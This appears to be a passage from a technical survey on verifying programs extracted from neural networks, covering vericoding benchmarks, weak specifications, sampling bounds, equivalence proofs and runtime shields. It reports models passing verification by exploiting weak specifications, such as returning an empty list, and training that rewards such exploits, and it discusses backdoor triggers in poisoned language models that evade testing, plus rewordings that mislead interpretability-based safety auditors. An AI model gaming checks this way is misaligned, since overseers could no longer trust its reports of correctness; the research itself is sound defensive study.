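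The vericoding results don't directly measure how well AI could verify extracted programs, because in vericoding the model can rewrite the code to make the proof easier. If the aim is to preserve the algorithm that a network learned, the code is fixed and only the proof is missing. DafnyBench, an older benchmark, is closer to this situation. It contains 782 programs with their specifications, and the model has to fill in the invariants and other hints that Dafny needs. The best result was 68% in June 2024. By September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 89%, and about 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model. But the DafnyBench programs come from public code and earlier benchmarks, so they may be easier to understand than extracted programs with numbers like 884 in them.

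In 2026, Tan built a system that breaks a Lean proof into smaller goals and revises the ones that fail. On a small pilot set from the vericoding benchmark, it raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2% without changing the underlying model. *Vero* (2026) sets a harder task, testing agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on whole repositories of Lean code. It counts a repository as solved only if the agent proves every specification. Partial scores can be misleading, because an agent may prove many easy specifications but fail to prove one that its code violates.

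Success rates are much lower on some tasks that start from a plain-language description. VeriContest is a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier end-to-end result on its LeetCode problems was 5.51%, by GPT-5.5. The paper's own system, which writes the specification, code and proof, reached 7.79%, but the two figures are hard to compare because the number of attempts and other conditions differed. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on plain-language descriptions of 11 problems, and five of them never produced a Dafny program that passed verification.

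*SWE-Proof* (2026) added formal specifications and proofs to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the result. The paper identifies writing the specification as the main unsolved challenge for models.

### Cheaper proofs and the choice of specification

A system that searches for a verified program takes S as given and tries programs and proofs until the verifier accepts one. The search does not depend on what anyone intended. If S allows a useless program, that program may well be the easiest to verify, so a better system may only find it sooner.

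One specification in the vericoding benchmark was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing the duplicates. It required the output to be in order, and it required a number to be in the output exactly when that number is in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty list satisfies both requirements, because it is in order and no number is in it or occurs once in it. A model wrote a program that always returns an empty list, and Lean accepted the proof.

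Bursuc and colleagues then inspected a random sample of successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Feng and colleagues also found defects in roughly 10% of the specifications they examined in two benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, even though other researchers had published these as correct answers.

Training a model to produce proofs can make this worse, because the training rewards whatever the verifier accepts. When Tan trained open models on Dafny tasks, the share of their programs that passed verification rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models learned to exploit weak specifications. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, the share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the tasks and training method both changed, we can't tell from these numbers how much of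 the original gain came from exploiting specifications.

Verification rates may be high even when there is little to verify. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler then turns into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple coding problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked things like whether those programs finish, but not whether they give the right answer. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report verification rates rather than the method, because the prompt they copied from the original method contained an example with no postcondition.

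Requiring a postcondition doesn't fully solve the problem. Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to a separate specification, but on two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the programs that passed this check failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also cause these failures.

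Stronger specifications tend to need harder proofs, so making proofs easier to produce lets people demand more, such as ordinary addition instead of ten-bit addition. The MIPS adder would fail that specification, and an AI system could respond by changing the program to write an eleventh digit and proving the new program correct. But the original adder also has a valid proof for ten-bit addition, and no improvement in proving would show which of the two programs someone wanted.

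## Checking that the program and the network behave alike

When the network N is the system that runs, a proof about the program P helps only to the extent that N gives the same answers as P, or answers close enough to meet the specification. The network from which the verified adder was distilled could still get some sums wrong, and bounding how many requires a different kind of evidence.

### From the program to the network

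If P meets S on every input in X, then wherever N violates S it must also disagree with P, because S allows P(x) and forbids N(x). So for inputs drawn from any distribution D on X,

Pr[N violates S] ≤ Pr[N(x) ≠ P(x)] = ε.

The true violation rate can't be above ε, as long as both refer to the same distribution, but it may be much lower. For example, if S allows any route to a destination, N and P could choose different routes every time without either violating S.

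Inputs in use rarely follow the test distribution exactly. Suppose no input is more than ρ times as likely in use as it was in testing. Then the inputs on which N and P differ are together at most ρ times as likely as before, so in use

Pr[N violates S] ≤ ρε.

For example, suppose N and P differ on 48 of the 2²⁰ pairs of ten-digit binary numbers. If all pairs are equally likely in testing, ε is about 0.005%. If people then use the adder only for numbers below 32, each of the 1,024 possible pairs is 1,024 times as likely as in testing, and the bound rises to 4.7%. N would fail that often if all 48 errors were on pairs of numbers below 32. If some input occurs in use but could never have come up in testing, ρ is infinite and the bound is useless.

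Exact agreement is too strict a requirement for numerical outputs, since a network that gives 0.4999 where the program gives 0.5 counts as disagreeing. Approximate agreement is enough if P meets S with a margin d, meaning that for every x in X, S allows every output within distance d of P(x). N can then violate S only where it differs from P by more than d. For example, if S limits a motor to 100 revolutions per minute and P provably never sets it above 95, N can differ from P by up to 5 without violating S.

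We then need to know how often the difference exceeds d, which we can't determine from the average error alone. With an average error of 0.009, the error could still exceed 0.1 on nearly 9% of inputs.

### What a perfect test batch shows

ε is usually unknown, so people estimate it from a sample, such as the 65,536 examples in Michaud and colleagues' test batch. For the adder, checking N against the right answers is the same as comparing it with P, assuming the Python matches the Dafny version.

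Suppose N is wrong on k of the 2²⁰ pairs, and each test picks a pair uniformly and independently. One test misses the wrong pairs with probability 1 − k/2²⁰. All 65,536 tests, or 2¹⁶, miss them with probability

(1 − k/2²⁰)^(2¹⁶) ≈ e^(−k/16).

A network with one wrong pair would pass about 94% of the time. With 16 wrong pairs it would pass 37% of the time, and with 48, about 5%. A perfect batch is therefore good evidence that fewer than 48 pairs are wrong, but very weak evidence that none are.

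The same calculation works for any number of tests. If N passes n independent tests, we can rule out a disagreement rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a network with that rate would pass all of them only about 5% of the time. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so sampling is practical even for enormous input spaces, but a small disagreement rate can still mean a huge number of errors. After 65,536 successful tests on 64-digit numbers, the rate is again probably below 0.005%, but about 1.6 × 10³⁴ pairs could still be wrong. The perfect match on 49,189 Breakout states also comes from a sample, so it doesn't rule out disagreements on other states.

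The search for a network weakens the evidence further, because MIPS kept training networks, five at a time, until one passed. If every network it trained had 48 wrong pairs, each would have a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of these flawed networks passed would be 23% for five networks and over 99% for 100. To keep that overall chance at 5% with 100 candidates, we could rule out only networks with about 122 or more wrong pairs. A better solution is to draw a new test batch after the search ends and use it to test only the network that passed.

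None of this is necessary for ten-digit numbers, because anyone with the network can run it on every pair, as with the Python program, and check each answer directly against S, without using P. They would have to use the same floating-point arithmetic as the deployed system. Checking every pair of 64-bit numbers would take about 11 trillion years, even at a billion billion pairs per second.

### Rare inputs and hidden triggers

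A network's errors may follow a pattern that random tests are unlikely to hit. For example, a network might add binary numbers correctly except when a carry starts in the ones column and passes through every other column, as in 1 + 1,023. With ten columns, this happens for 512 pairs, or one in 2,048, so a batch of 65,536 random tests would almost certainly include some of them. With 64 columns, it happens for one pair in 2⁶⁵, so random testing would effectively never find the fault. But a programmer or an attacker might well start by adding 1 to the largest possible number, which would expose it.

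An attacker who chooses the inputs can pick one on which N and P disagree and use it every time. The error rate is then 100%, however small ε was in testing. To rule this out, N and P must agree on every input, or their difference must never exceed the margin.

Someone can also plant such an input during training, like the keyword that made Goworek and colleagues' poisoned language models produce gibberish. Suppose someone could distill one of these models, N, into a program, P, and tested whether the two matched on ordinary text. If the keyword appears in one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. P could then match N on every test without containing anything about the keyword. A proof that P never produces gibberish might be valid even though N still produces it when given the keyword.

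Extraction makes this kind of omission more likely because it keeps what matters on the data and discards the rest. When Huang and colleagues prune a program, they would probably remove a part that responds only to a secret keyword, since it has no effect on inputs without that keyword. Their 90% threshold also allows far more disagreement than omitting such a trigger would cause. Losing the trigger is an improvement if P is the system that runs, but if N runs, the proof describes a program without the trigger while the network still has it.

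Reading the weights doesn't yet reliably reveal what testing misses. Astra never found the keyword, and when the poisoning came at the end of training, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

Even without a planted trigger, a small change of wording can make an interpretation misleading. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies networks trained to stand in for parts of a language model. These networks express the model's activity as a short list of features with readable labels. People draw conclusions about the model from this list, much as they do from a distilled Python program. In one example, the main features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen concern pathogens, and a safety auditor would block the request. After a slight rewording, the main features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would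 let it through.

Ladner and Althoff measured this effect on five families of models. They listed the 20 strongest features before and after a change of wording, then divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. When they replaced one word with a synonym, this overlap fell to between 0.27 and 0.70 in the worst layer, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, it fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. The stand-ins may not cause all of this drop, because the models are also sensitive to wording. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym replacements.

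### Proving agreement on every input

When there are too many inputs to try, the alternative is to prove that N and P agree. Most research on such proofs compares two neural networks, usually an original and a pruned copy, which has had weights removed to make it smaller or faster. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) considers two standards. One requires the numerical outputs to stay within a set tolerance of each other on every input in a region. The other, top-1 equivalence, requires both networks to rank the same class first. Checking either standard is coNP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. All known methods therefore take exponential time in the worst case.

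Verifiers usually begin with the set of possible inputs and work out what values each layer could produce. The exact set of values quickly becomes too complicated, so they enclose it in a simpler, slightly larger shape. If the larger shape contains no violation, the proof is sound. If it contains one, it may be a false alarm. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual remedy in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. The verifier splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a unit's input is positive or negative, and tries again on each. Every split adds cases, so the work can grow very fast.

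Comparing two networks by analysing each one separately loses information. Suppose the networks are identical and the output of each lies between 0 and 1. From these ranges alone, a verifier can prove only that the difference between the outputs lies between −1 and 1. If the verifier tracks the difference from the start, the difference begins at 0 and stays there through every layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example where this method proves two copies of a network equivalent. Teuber and colleagues used the method on networks that classify sprays of particles from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Their verifier was typically over 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier.

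For top-1 equivalence, however, tracking the difference didn't help. If two classes are nearly tied, even a tiny difference between the networks can change which comes first. Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker property that requires agreement only where a network is confident. On this property, their tool certified more than four times as many test cases as α,β-CROWN. Less confident cases would still need a separate argument.

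These speedups depend on the two networks having similar weights. A distilled program has no weights, and if someone converted it into a network, its layers probably wouldn't line up with N's. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) deals with large models, but it aims to show that two implementations compute the same function by rewriting groups of operations as equivalent ones. That suits an engineer who has rearranged a model's calculations, but it is much harder to see how rewriting could turn trained weights into a rule about carries.

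For the adder, we could try a more direct proof using the four clusters that MIPS found, one for each combination of digit and carry. We would draw a small box around each cluster. For every point in each box and each of the four possible pairs of input digits, we would check that the network's next state lands in the box that the program's rule predicts. We would also check that the network outputs the correct digit from every point in each box. If these checks succeed and the initial state behaves like a carry of 0, then N and P agree on numbers of any length, by the same column-by-column argument as before.

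Only 16 transitions need checking, each involving a small network and a two-dimensional region. The recorded states aren't enough by themselves, because they come from sampled inputs. If some point in a box leads outside every box, the network might drift further with each column and eventually make a mistake. The proof would then fail, even if the network had passed every test.

Ladner and Althoff used formal verification on stand-ins for single layers of a language model. For a given sentence, they construct a region containing the layer's activity on various rewordings of it. A verifier tries to prove that the layer and its stand-in never differ by more than δ within that region. Repeating this with different values of δ gives an upper limit on the difference, and deliberate attacks show how large it can actually get.

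For GPT-2, both figures rise in the later layers, so a weak verifier isn't the only problem. Ladner and Althoff doubt that the stand-ins for those layers still allow a meaningful interpretation. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed.

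Each of these proofs covers one layer and the neighbourhood of one sentence. Existing verifiers can't track a set of rewordings through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff had to construct the region separately at each layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise extends findings about attention from a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. Neither method covers a language model on every input.

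### Verifying the network directly

Another option is to leave out P and prove that (x, N(x)) is in S for every x in X, which makes the agreement premise unnecessary. Like Dafny's solver, the verifier tries to show that no input violates the property, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains.

Researchers most often study local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image it classifies correctly if it gives the same answer for every image within a small distance. This protects against slight alterations, but only to the chosen images. Fukuda and colleagues address a broader property, global robustness, which requires similar inputs to produce similar outputs anywhere in a given range. They tested their method on 817 problems involving networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs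 and traffic signs. It outperformed earlier methods but is incomplete, so it may fail to prove a property that is true.

Global robustness also compares the network only with itself. A network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, whether or not the answer is right. Proving a network correct requires a specification of the correct outputs, and nobody has a formula for what counts as a traffic sign in a photograph. Teuber and colleagues point out that equivalence to a reference network is comparatively easy to specify. For tasks like addition, a verified program could be the reference, which is one reason to extract P even if N will be the one running.

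### Using an interpretation to shorten the proof

An interpretation can help with a proof about N without matching N exactly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no feedforward network. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number smaller by 1, and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

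There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them gives its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the networks, so a typical network gets about 13,000 inputs wrong. Gross and colleagues then looked for calculations that take less compute but still guarantee a minimum accuracy. In one, they prove that a network handles a sequence correctly if it correctly handles certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). This reduces the number of cases from roughly the fourth power of 64 to the third.

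Still cheaper proofs rely on more of the interpretation. They group together all numbers well below the largest, for example, and assume the worst about them. The average results were:

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

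The second method takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its result applies to the trained network itself. But it guarantees an average over equally likely inputs, so the earlier problems with changed distributions and attackers remain. At 95.31%, nearly 790,000 inputs have no guarantee, though the network gets most of them right. In principle, someone could restrict the precondition to the inputs the calculation certifies.

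Gross and colleagues found that small errors in the interpretation are a major obstacle. When they replaced several of a network's matrices with simpler approximations, each replacement introduced a small error. But a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest, among other options, replacing the worst-case guarantee with a heuristic estimate of what typically happens, but that gives up the protection against rare inputs.

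Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used an argument much like the margin bound. Their networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. They built an idealized network from their interpretation and calculated how far its score for the correct answer exceeds its scores for all other answers. They then bounded how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the difference is too small to put another answer ahead, the real network must also give the correct answer.

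Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. Their method was only three times as fast as trying every input, and with 14,400 possible inputs, trying them all is easy anyway. They couldn't derive any useful guarantee from either of two earlier explanations of how these networks work, which contradicted each other. An attempted proof can therefore expose gaps in an interpretation that had seemed convincing.

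In these experiments, people had to devise a proof for each type of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a stand-in that describes many layers with one shared set of features. The difficulty is again that errors grow. At each layer, the proof multiplies the existing error by the most that the layer could amplify it, then adds the layer's own error. If every layer could amplify errors tenfold, an error of 0.001 could grow to 1 after three more layers, even without the errors those layers add.

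The paper's main experiments use a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The method gives useful bounds within a single feedforward layer of this model, but not for the whole model. The paper also reports early evidence that interactions between features could help detect models with hidden triggers. An investigator might use these interactions to identify a suspicious model, but they wouldn't prove that a model has no trigger.

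## Choosing what to run: the network, the program, or the network with a checker

Proving that a trained network matches its program is very hard. Whether the proof is needed depends on whether people run N alone, P alone, or N with a runtime checker, which tests each output against S and substitutes P's output for any that fails.

| What runs | What someone has to prove | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
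| N alone | N stays close enough to P on every input, or N meets S directly | A proof that is out of reach for most networks |
| P alone | P meets S | Anything that N does well and P doesn't |
| N with a checker, and P as the fallback | P meets S, and the checker accepts only outputs that S allows | Extra computing time, and a specification that a machine can check quickly |

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot or a player in a game.

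### The network alone

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied networks that steer five simulated drones around a grid to reach three targets. They distilled the networks into decision trees, which chose the same move as the networks 97.9% of the time. They then used a model checker, which calculates how likely an event is in a mathematical model of a system, and found a 0.3% chance of a collision in a 200-step episode, below their limit of 1%.

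That figure is for the trees, but the networks fly the drones, and the networks choose a different move from the trees 2.1% of the time. If any disagreement could cause a collision, the networks' collision probability is at most 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. To lower the bound to 1%, the disagreement rate would have to fall to 0.0035%.

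Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks themselves and found collisions in 0.2% of 10,000 episodes. Only 7% of the disagreements happened close to another drone, which helps explain why collisions stayed rare. These results are encouraging, but the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation, which would have been just as informative without the trees. Even the 0.3% is an estimate, because the model relies on sampled data about how neighbouring drones behave.

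The alternative is to verify the network directly, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes a wide range of methods. Direct verification is especially hard for controllers, because the proof has to account for the network's effects on its surroundings over many steps. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) found the leading network verifiers of the time ineffective for systems with complex dynamics and no time limit.

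### The program alone

If P runs alone, N matters only as a teacher, and a high reward is a better goal for P than close agreement with N. Bastani and colleagues give an example that works like a corridor, with a prize behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A program that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door but wins nothing, while one that always walks right wins nearly as much as the network despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

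Their extraction method, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to states where a wrong move does more harm. It runs the current tree, looks up what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree on those moves. For the Atari version of Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues had no mathematical description of the Atari game, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses. They could prove this only for their simplified Pong.

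Programs are also fairly easy to repair. In simplified Pong, the network did not lose from the position where the tree lost, so the distillation had introduced a fault. Besides lengthening the paddle, Bastani and colleagues fixed this by changing only the program, adding a question at the top of the tree. A solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses, even with the original paddle. They did not need to check whether the repaired tree still matched the network.

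A proof about a controller may cover only a short time. In the cart-pole task, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart back and forth. VIPER extracted a decision tree with a single question that balanced the pole for all 200 steps in every test, but the proof covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tried to verify six controllers for 200 steps. All six had near-perfect average scores, and three were trees the researchers had extracted with VIPER. All six passed at ten steps, but none passed at 200. The verifier sometimes raises false alarms, but the researchers found real failures in two of the VIPER trees. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed it.

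König and colleagues then used the verifier's results for further training. When the verifier finds that a tree could reach an unsafe state, their method traces the path back several steps and starts new training episodes from there. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Most runs stopped because the verifier ran out of memory, so the true number may be higher. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, probably because the extra training episodes ended at step 200.

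Results were better on a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. None of the original trees passed verification. In 53 of 60 runs, the method produced a tree that provably gets the car out within 200 steps from every starting position, and the average score rose. Retraining from ordinary starting positions worked in 46 of 60 runs, so the counterexamples helped but weren't essential.

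### The network with a checker

Suppose a system outputs N(x) if (x, N(x)) is in S, and P(x) otherwise. Then for every x that satisfies the precondition:

- If N(x) passes the check, the output is N(x), and (x, N(x)) is in S.
- If N(x) fails the check, the output is P(x), and (x, P(x)) is in S by the proof about P.

This argument doesn't depend on how N works, so N can be any size, and P doesn't have to imitate it closely. But the checker has to be correct, and it has to finish early enough to leave time to run P if N's output fails the check.

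A checker can't test some specifications by looking at one output. Global robustness, for example, compares the outputs for different inputs. Other specifications take too long to check. A checker can quickly confirm that a route avoids closed roads, but confirming that no shorter route exists could take as long as finding the shortest route. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest requiring AI systems to supply a safety proof with each action they recommend. The checker would then only have to check the proof, though the AI system would still have to find one in time.

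The network is worth running only if S allows more than one output for some inputs. The adder's specification allows only one output for each pair of numbers, so a checked network would always give the same answer as P, but more slowly. Where S allows several outputs, mistakes in S are more dangerous with a checked network than with P alone, because the checked network could produce any bad output that S wrongly allows, while P alone does harm only if it produces one of them.

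Controllers need a stricter check, because an action can be harmless in itself but make a later accident unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second might need 40 metres to stop. If it is 41 metres from a wall and the network proposes to hold that speed for another second, the car would not crash during that second, but it would end up 21 metres from the wall, where no fallback could prevent a crash.

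The solution is an invariant, like the one in the adder proof. Let φ be a set of states that contains no unsafe state and the system never leaves while P is in control. For the car, φ contains the states in which it has room to stop, and P applies the brakes. The checker accepts N's action only if the next state is in φ. Otherwise it uses P's action, which also leads to a state in φ. So a system that starts in φ stays there, as long as the checker predicts the next state correctly.

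Zhu and colleagues built checkers of this kind, which researchers call shields, for 15 simulated control systems. In one system, a network has to keep a pendulum upright. They searched for a simple formula that imitates the network and they could prove safe. One such formula sets the control force to −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity, so it pushes back harder the further and faster the pendulum falls. When they couldn't prove one formula safe from every starting position, they proved it safe for a smaller region and added more formulas until the regions covered every starting position. With a limit of 23 degrees on the pendulum's angle, they needed three formulas.

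Over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, the network broke this limit 60 times on its own and never with the shield, which overrode only 65 of the 5 million decisions. Seven of the 15 networks never failed even without a shield. The other eight failed between 8 and 371 times without one, but never with one.

The shields added less than 10% to the running time in every system except an oscillator with 18 variables, where the shield intervened 93,703 times and added 21%. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. A more permissive invariant can reduce interventions, but it may take longer to check. For a simulated self-driving car, using more complicated polynomials to describe the invariant φ cut interventions by only 4% and raised the added running time from 7% to 27%.

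Building a new shield can also adapt the system to new conditions without retraining the network. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in cart-pole by 15 centimetres, the network failed three times in 1,000 runs. They built a new shield in about four minutes, and it prevented these failures. Training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes.

These shields rely on a known model of the physics and a proved fallback, but more recent designs relax these requirements. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts with bounds on unknown quantities and improves them from observations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a model of the dynamics and has to account for its uncertainty, and it still assumes a linear fallback controller with a known invariant.

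In *RECREG* (2026), the fallback is learned, and the guarantee holds only if the shield can correctly determine when that fallback would keep the system safe. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one instead of switching to a separate program. This keeps the action closer to the one the network proposed, but it assumes that someone already knows which actions are safe in each state.

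### Whether code can perform as well

The programs that Zhu and colleagues extracted were safe, but on all 15 systems the program alone took more steps to settle into a steady state than the shielded network did. The difference was only 2.5% for an electric motor, but the program for the self-driving car took three and a half times as many steps.

This seems to contradict Tegmark and Omohundro, who expect no loss of performance when verified code replaces a network. They must be right in one sense, because a network is already a program. Anyone can write out its multiplications in Python and get the same outputs, apart from rounding. But proving anything about that program is as hard as verifying the network, so the claim is useful only if some program performs as well as the network and is simple enough to verify.

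If performance means speed, small controllers support the claim. The three-formula pendulum program needs at most a few hundred multiplications per decision, compared with about 49,000 for the network.

The evidence is mixed on whether programs perform as well as the networks. VIPER's trees matched the networks on both versions of Pong and on cart-pole. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored about 4% less than the network, and Bastani and colleagues reported no proof about it. Zhu and colleagues used only linear formulas because these are easy to verify, so their results show the performance lost to that restriction, not to using programs in general. More complicated programs might match the networks, but they would be harder to prove safe.

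A program that is less capable than the network might still be the better choice if it copes better with unfamiliar situations, and several studies had concluded that programs do. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined the experiments in four papers. They found that networks could do as well as programs after simple changes to their training, such as limiting their inputs to those the programs received or rewarding more cautious behaviour. They still think programs may have an advantage on tasks that need certain algorithmic structures, such as a stack, and call for benchmarks that test this.

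Extraction has worked mainly on tasks that have a short solution. Kobayashi, Sekiyama and colleagues (2021) explicitly require this for their method in *Toward Neural-Network-Guided Program Synthesis and Verification*. They trained a network to recognize pairs of numbers that satisfy two inequalities, one of which was 2x + 3y + 9 < 0. Half of the network's hidden units had weights in a ratio of roughly 2:3:9, which reveals the inequality. They then discarded the network and used a conventional algorithm to combine the inequalities into a formula.

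Tegmark and Omohundro have much larger tasks in mind, such as translation, image generation and chatbots, where networks outperform anything people can code. Nobody has yet extracted a program for a task close to this size. So the claim looks right for tasks with a short algorithm, but there is very little evidence for it on the tasks where networks are most valuable.

### Tegmark's conjecture

In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark gave a reason to expect this to change. He conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted as code grows with its intelligence. Cats can't write down any of what they know, while people can turn a modest fraction of their knowledge into code. He suggested that a superintelligent system would be very good at analysing its own knowledge and exporting it as provably safe code.

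The comparison between cats and people is weak evidence, since people also have language and centuries of practice at writing things down. Even if the extractable share of knowledge grows, there may not be less to worry about. Suppose one system knows 100 things and can write down 20, while a later system knows 10,000 and can write down 5,000. The extractable share has risen from 20% to 50%, but the number of opaque things has risen from 80 to 5,000.

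Timing is another problem, which Tegmark and Omohundro raised in 2023. A system may need at least human-level general intelligence to convert all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late for safety. Partly for this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed having a separate AI system examine the network. If the conjecture is true only of systems describing themselves, we can't use it to predict how well a separate system would do.

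Researchers could test the conjecture by giving a series of increasingly capable models the same tasks, including image recognition and translation. They would measure how well each model does a task directly, how well its code does the task without any learned weights, and how much of the code they can verify. The conjecture would gain support if the performance gap between model and code shrank as the models became more capable, even on tasks for which nobody knows a short algorithm. If the gap shrank only for arithmetic and simple games, that would count against it.

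Better vericoding scores don't answer this question, because in vericoding the specification already states what the code should do. The digit-recognition test by Goworek and colleagues is more relevant. In it, Astra's networks did far worse than a trained one. But the test covered only one model, which wrote weights instead of code, so it can't show a trend.

### Writing verified code directly

Tegmark now presents vericoding as the way to get knowledge out of networks. In his example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invents an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. People would ask Bengio to write the code, and then verify it, rather than ask him to steer the rocket. Tegmark also said that his group was verifying the messaging app Signal, which people had already written.

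In this approach P doesn't have to imitate anything, so its fidelity doesn't matter. It doesn't always need a network as a teacher, either. The trees that König and colleagues retrained had learned their tasks directly. But a teacher can still help. Zhu and colleagues tried repeatedly to train a linear pendulum controller directly under a tight limit on the control force, but failed. When they used a trained network as a guide, they quickly found a linear program that worked.

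A network also supplies information about what people want. Zhu and colleagues looked for the program closest to the network among those they could prove safe. The specification only had to describe safety, because the program picked up other desired behavior, such as bringing the pendulum to rest quickly, by imitating the network. Without a network to imitate, the specification has to include everything that matters. If it requires only that the pendulum stay within 23 degrees of upright, a program that keeps it swinging to 22 degrees forever will pass verification.

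## Writing a specification that says what was meant

Keeping a pendulum upright is a loose goal, so it's easy to leave something out of the specification. The same problem arises in tasks with a definite right answer, such as sorting a list of numbers. It's easy to write a specification of sorting that a program can satisfy by always returning an empty list.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it accepts nothing that the intent rejects. It is complete if it rejects nothing that the intent accepts. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, apply both terms separately to preconditions and postconditions. Their example is a program that looks for a number in a sorted list. It returns the first position at which the number occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if the number isn't there. A specification for this program can go wrong in four ways:

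| | Unsound | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Doesn't require a sorted list, so it accepts [3, 2, 3] | Requires each number to be larger than the one before, so it rejects [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| Postcondition | Accepts any position where the number occurs, such as position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 | Doesn't allow −1, so it rejects the right answer when the number is missing |

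An unsound postcondition is dangerous because a wrong program can pass verification. This is the mistake that the specification premise rules out. An incomplete precondition is also dangerous, because the proof then doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers, which people will search. The other two mistakes usually just waste time. For instance, if an unsound precondition allows unsorted lists, a fast search that relies on the list being sorted will fail verification.

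Some researchers use these words differently. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it doesn't reject correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour, which is roughly the reverse. A reader therefore needs to check what a writer means by a "sound" specification.

### Sorting three numbers

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts numbers into ascending order, and first writes a postcondition requiring each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before it. For the input [3, 1, 2], the correct output [1, 2, 3] satisfies this postcondition, but so does the empty list, because it contains nothing out of order.

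The second draft adds that the output must have the same length as the input. This excludes the empty list but still accepts [0, 0, 0]. One specification that Bursuc and colleagues show from their benchmark has the same weakness. It is for convolution, an operation that combines two lists into a longer one, and it requires only that the output has the right length, so a list of zeros of that length would satisfy it.

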